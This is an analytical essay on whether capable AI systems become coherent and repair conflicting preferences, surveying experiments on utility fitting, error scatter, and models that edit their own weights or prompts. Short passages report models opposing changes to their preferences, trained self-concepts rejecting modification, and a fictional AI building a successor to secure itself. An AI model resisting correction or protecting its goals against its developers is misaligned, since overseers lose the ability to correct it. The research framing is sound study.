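In the discussion under *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), DragonGod asks whether anyone would take a pill that turned them into a maximizer of a single simple utility function, and argues that agents with changeable values don't remake themselves this way. One participant expected such agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but not to become maximizers in everything, because that would go against their existing preferences. Another pointed out that an agent could refuse the pill and still build a separate maximizer. The fictional forecast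 *AI 2027* describes a similar case. An AI system with conflicting drives can't decide which of them are its real goals, so it designs a successor with the single goal of making the world safe for the original system, and leaves the rest for later.

### Whether capable minds become coherent

Omohundro assumes that capable systems will move towards coherence, but 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, doubts that capability and coherence go together. 1a3orn made the argument in a quickly written post, probably from late 2025, since replies to it cite research from that September. In 1a3orn's account, people who want to become more capable earn money, befriend powerful people and take courses. People who want to be less conflicted take long walks to reflect on what they have wanted over the years, try very different activities, or take psychedelic mushrooms. These pursuits compete for time, because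 becoming more capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming less conflicted requires knowledge of oneself. People who seek complete inner harmony can devote their whole lives to it and accomplish little else.

1a3orn suspects the cause lies in how minds learn. Children and AI models both absorb many habits and impulses from others long before they can reflect on them. By the time they can ask why they act as they do, they can't see the answer, and there may be no single goal behind their actions. An AI system that learned this way would start improving itself in much the same position as an adult who wonders why she keeps putting things off. 1a3orn offers this as a reason for doubt rather than a proof.

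Some replies challenged the examples. One participant defined coherence as avoiding actions that bring less of everything one wants. By this standard, very capable people act coherently most of the time without taking mushrooms, especially when they pursue something definite such as money. Another observed that people who seek coherence may have unusual trouble with it, which would make their methods look less effective than they are.

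Much of the evidence about people is consistent with this modest kind of coherence, but people such as financial traders and weather forecasters achieve it one activity at a time. Many of the gym members who misjudged their attendance presumably managed well enough at work.

Another reply was that internal conflict wastes effort. Its author imagined himself as a robot operated by two ferrets, one eager to argue online and the other to eat bagels. If they fight over the controls, both get less than they could by cooperating, so they have reason to agree on a plan. He also described leaving his phone outside his bedroom so that he wouldn't lie in bed reading Twitter at midnight. He meant this as an example of becoming more coherent, but in the terms used here it is binding, because he still wants to read Twitter at that hour.

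Another participant expected the parts of a mind with long-term goals to take over eventually, because only they plan ahead. These parts would restrain the short-sighted ones and bargain with one another. 1a3orn answered that data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its own current state does. Training that rewards only short tasks will strengthen whatever serves short tasks, and the other parts may combine against one that tries to dominate. People have decades to bring their impulses into line with their long-term goals, and they progress slowly. However, they have had no way to edit those impulses.

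### Coherent processes with incoherent parts

Long tasks are a better reason to expect coherence. A system that changed its goals every five minutes could not write a large program or run a business. Developers want systems that can do such work, so they have to build systems that stick to a goal, whether or not the systems would learn to do so on their own.

1a3orn finds this more plausible, partly because it doesn't require the mind itself to become coherent, only a process that uses the mind. A model's weights might go on producing conflicting tendencies while one run of the model, with its instructions, notes and checks, is directed at a single goal from start to finish. Similarly, when someone multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand, everything she does for twenty minutes serves one purpose, even if she is badly torn about her career.

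External constraints alone can make a process coherent. A developer can surround a model with tests and reminders without changing its tendencies, and another run with different instructions might then work towards an incompatible goal. Success at long tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model's tendencies have improved, just as an employee who meets deadlines at work may still procrastinate at home.

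The difference between the mind and the process would shrink if models carried more from one task to the next. People in the discussion disagreed about how soon this might happen. Some expected models to keep learning after release, so that a conflict resolved in one run would stay resolved in later ones. 1a3orn saw little need to join the runs together, and thought that a single run far longer than any in training might become less coherent.

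A system also needs to be consistent only in matters that affect its task. A system that spends a week repairing software has to remember what it is repairing, but we can't tell from that work whether it weighs money against time in the same way when it plans a holiday. Bigger processes don't always become more coherent as they become more capable, either. In a related discussion, one participant judged that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more.

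### How far each explanation carries over

The low-payoff explanation applies least to AI systems, because many copies can benefit from the work of one repair. It would still apply to faults that almost never matter and to repairs that put valuable goals at risk.

Unawareness should also be less of a problem for AI, provided that someone tests the system's behavior. The gym members predicted their attendance using only their memories and good intentions. An AI system or its developer could run copies through a simulated month and count the lapses. A system that relied on its own account of itself might be as badly mistaken as the gym members, since it can't observe most of its internal processing.

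The inability explanation applies partly to AI systems. An AI system with permission to edit itself would escape the human lack of access and the slowness of trial and error, but for now it would share the lack of understanding. This limits how well the explanation defends Omohundro, because a defender who says that people lacked adequate tools has to admit that current AI systems lack some of them too. The lack of understanding could disappear quickly if interpretability turns out to be as easy as Cammarata hopes.

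Unwillingness to change is the human limit that an AI system would share most. Copying, testing and editing all help an agent make a change it has decided on, but they don't help it decide which of its conflicting preferences to keep. Salib's argument gives such an agent a further reason not to change itself, since it could lose the goals it cares about most if it made a mistake. However, developers can train the agent towards whichever preference suits them without its consent, and this may well make it more coherent. That coherence would be evidence of what the developers wanted, but only weak evidence that the system had any drive to correct itself.

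## What current AI systems show about coherence and self-correction

Researchers can test a language model's preferences far more thoroughly than a person's, because they can ask the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations without boredom or memory of earlier choices affecting the answers. Since 2025, several groups have used this method to test whether models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable.

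### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's answers.

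Their method allows for some wavering. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

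Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one among Memphis, New York and Chicago, compared with 25 percent if the choices were random. Larger models also assigned gambles values closer to the average value of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

Choices over time followed a different pattern. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. As model size increased, a hyperbolic discount curve fit the choices better and a constant discount rate fit them worse. They take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the future. But Ainslie uses hyperbolic discounting to explain why people abandon their plans, so on this measure larger models looked more like inconsistent humans. The researchers always made the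 sooner sum available immediately and never let a model choose again when a later date arrived, so they didn't show that any model would reverse its choice.

They also left out models whose answers produced no consistent discount curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports discount rates that varied enormously from trial to trial. When a small model with 4 billion weights wrote out its reasoning before answering, this only strengthened its present bias. For example, it cited the risk of inflation as a reason not to wait seven days.

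### How much the fitted rankings prove

A utility function can fit most of a model's choices and still miss a lot of incoherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these sets and had models choose between every version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model chooses version 4 over some statement half the time, it should choose the more attractive version 5 at least as often.

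On average, models kept all seven versions in order in 59.5 percent of these comparisons. The test is strict, since one misplaced answer in 20 is enough to fail, and most choices did follow a clear trend. The failures don't come from misunderstanding which version is better. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better version 99 percent of the time when it saw two side by side, but it kept all seven in order against an outside statement only 41 percent of the time.

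| Model | In order without reasoning | In order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, Mini. Reasoning before answering helped five of the six models. Reasoning this way is a little like Savage working through Allais's gambles ticket by ticket, except that each model saw only one choice at a time and so could not check its choices against each other for contradictions.

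The remaining cycles may also reflect more than random error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Random error around a single ranking could not explain how often such cycles appeared. In many cases, a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the choices better, much as Anna, Ben and Clara each have consistent preferences but their combined votes form a cycle.

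For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models. If Chawla and colleagues are right, a model would have to choose which ranking to keep before it could make itself coherent, and this is the difficulty behind the unwillingness explanation. But one small model also had an effective number of 4.9 for city populations, which have only one correct order. Some of the extra rankings may therefore reflect muddled knowledge instead of competing values.

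Another possible problem is that a model can state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models tended to choose an option because of its position, first or second, which can create cycles by itself. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the result for professional tasks could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues, who include Salib, reply that such a habit is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but choosing by position is a different fault from having conflicting desires.

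It is also unclear how much the fitted preferences affect the models' behavior beyond the choices they predict. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ranked outcomes using some of the choices made by seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of the rest. They then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the version produced after a plain request for more effort 77 percent of the time.

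Omohundro's traveller has a reason to reform because she wants the $300 she wasted. If a model works no harder for the outcomes it ranks highest, a contradiction in its ranking may not make it lose anything it cares about.

### Systematic and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. Several of these researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship program. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

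error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and each model below gives its two answers equally often:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
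| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 or 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 9 or 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or more erratic, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something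 like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The idea comes from a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. He had one group of people rank AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the coherence question asked partly how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, and a single ant ranked near the top, so people may have been judging how simple an entity's goals looked. A person who pursues many goals sensibly can still seem less coherent than an ant.

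A similar objection applies to the newer measurements by Hägele and colleagues, which track distance from the correct answer, not necessarily from any goal the model has. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is aiming at it consistently but shooting badly. Error-incoherence can also rise as a model improves, because it is the share of error due to variance. If the correct answer is 10, a model that used to answer 14 every time and now answers 9 or 11 equally often is far more accurate, but its error-incoherence has gone from 0 to 100 percent.

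The measure can also miss the incoherence Omohundro had in mind. His traveller makes the same expensive loop every time, so her behaviour has no variance.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They chose tasks with known answers because calculating bias requires them, and they leave hidden goals to later research. Their closest evidence about goals is a question about being disconnected, which Sonnet 4 answered differently nearly every time. This inconsistency suggests unstable preferences, at least about that subject. Several generations of models have also succeeded the ones they tested.

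Scattered errors are at least fairly easy to reduce. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Like the majority vote of three managers, averaging makes the result more reliable without changing the individual judgments.

### Coherence that comes from training

Even if larger models have more coherent preferences, none of these measurements shows a model making itself coherent. They compare finished models, whose preferences came from training. A larger model might give the same answer when the wording changes simply because it understands the questions better.

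Developers can also produce coherence on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models so that their utilities match the views of a citizens' assembly. In a trial with a simulated assembly, this reduced political bias. Ajayi and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for keeping their ladders in order. This route, which Grace described, requires no drive in the agent, because the agent's makers reform it.

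Training can also influence how a model talks about self-modification. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on dialogues that described them in different ways, and some of them then rejected changes to themselves more often than before. The choices were hypothetical, and no model had access to its own weights. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that larger models were more opposed to a future in which their preferences had flipped. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but a model that protects all its present preferences will also protect the ones that conflict with each other.

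Evidence for the drive toward rationality would have to come from a system that can change itself, finds a conflict in its preferences and chooses to remove it.

### Systems that edit themselves

Two systems from 2025 made self-modification practical. Self-Adapting Language Models write their own training examples and then train on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a programming agent and keeps a growing collection of working versions to build on. Both got better at their tasks, but the researchers chose the tests used to judge which changes were improvements.

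*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which an open model could directly edit its own 27 billion weights. The model had its graded answers to practice math problems and a limited number of chances to run itself. The researchers blocked all the usual training methods, so it had to reason out each change. One of its main faults was sometimes running out of space before answering. On one problem it had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

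The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model was also fairly careful, withdrawing its edit five times in the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted a change that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

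The 27-billion-parameter model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote part of the copy with random numbers and told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged part and replaced the random numbers without seeing the original values. The repaired copy reached 83 percent of the original model's accuracy on image tasks, although the model had used only mathematics problems to test the repair.

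These results weaken the argument that AI systems can't repair themselves until somebody fully understands their weights, because the model found some faults by measuring and testing. But Fan and colleagues told it what to improve, and mathematics problems have correct answers. A model trying to resolve a conflict between its current and future preferences has no correct answer to check its edit against.

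### Models that could change their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave programming agents more freedom. The agents started with an assigned value, such as openness or conservation. When they could revise their values at every step, the differences between their results shrank to about a third. Agents that began with openness did worse than those that had to keep it, while agents that began with conservation did better than those that had to keep that value. The agents evidently used their freedom, but the researchers had not given them conflicting values to reconcile, so the changes may just reflect a drift back toward the model's usual habits.

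The closest thing to free self-revision so far is Stroganov's experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). He let six models write and rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The models could test each draft in practice conversations, and they decided when to stop. In a third of the 54 runs, he told them they had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked with the tools.

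Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rewrites. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11 percent of its runs, and in one run it was still adding material after 101 versions. When a model stopped generally depended more on which model it was than on what Stroganov had asked it to do. This looks more like a habit from training than a judgment about how much improvement each model needed. If several of the models had been removing their own inconsistencies, they should have stopped when few were left, regardless of who had trained them.

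All six models kept writing that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models then behaved, and he did not show the models any conflicting choices. A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so even a model that used a prompt to make itself consistent would be following something like Ainslie's personal rules.

External rules of this kind can have a large effect on a model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes agents playing computer games with a separate record of their commitments. With the record, they never abandoned their goals. When the researchers removed it, the agent abandoned its goal in both runs where they could measure this. Two runs are very few, but the result resembles what happens to pension savings when people leave the employer that had enrolled them. The researchers built the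 record, just as the employer set up the enrollment, so neither the agents nor the employees had sought a commitment device.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

There seems to be no published study in which researchers show a language model its own conflicting choices and let it revise them, or let it bind its later choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on people would be a good starting point, and most of the methods it would need already exist:

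1. Have a model choose between tasks that it must then do, as Wang and colleagues did. Repeat each choice in both orders and keep only the conflicts that reappear.
2. Show the model some of these conflicts without saying that consistency is good. It may change a choice, keep everything as it is, or say that it sees no conflict.
3. Show it some false conflicts too, in which the choices fit together perfectly well. A model that "corrects" these equally often is only trying to please.
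4. Offer it a rule that will make its later choices for it, which would be binding, or further training on its revised choices, which would be repair.
5. Test it again in new conversations, with tasks it hasn't seen.

Each repair offered in the fourth step should require the model to do something it would rather avoid. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid long, tedious jobs such as putting words in alphabetical order, so the requirement could be extra work of that sort. Suppose a circular preference will lead a model to do five additional tedious jobs during the experiment. If the model prefers to avoid them and repair carries no other risk, it should accept a repair that requires two such jobs and decline one that requires eight. A model that accepts no matter how many jobs are required is probably doing so because consistency sounds good. If it declines even when very few are required,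 it is either unwilling to change or less averse to the work than its choices suggested.

Another version could test time inconsistency. A model with a week of work ahead could decide on Monday when to do the tedious part, then decide again when that day came. If it kept putting the work off, the researchers could show it the record and offer to lock its schedule. They could also ask it to predict its own behaviour before and after it saw the record, to measure how much of the problem came from not knowing that it puts work off.

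Training would still make a positive result hard to interpret. Models learn from a lot of text that praises consistency, and developers reward them for admitting mistakes, so a model might repair its preferences because that is what a good assistant would do. Researchers could check this by training some copies of a model to value consistency and others to be indifferent to it, and giving them all the same conflicting preferences about tasks. If only the first group did extra work to repair their preferences, the training would explain the result. If the indifferent copies also did so, but only when the repair saved more work than it took, they would be doing what Omohundro predicted.
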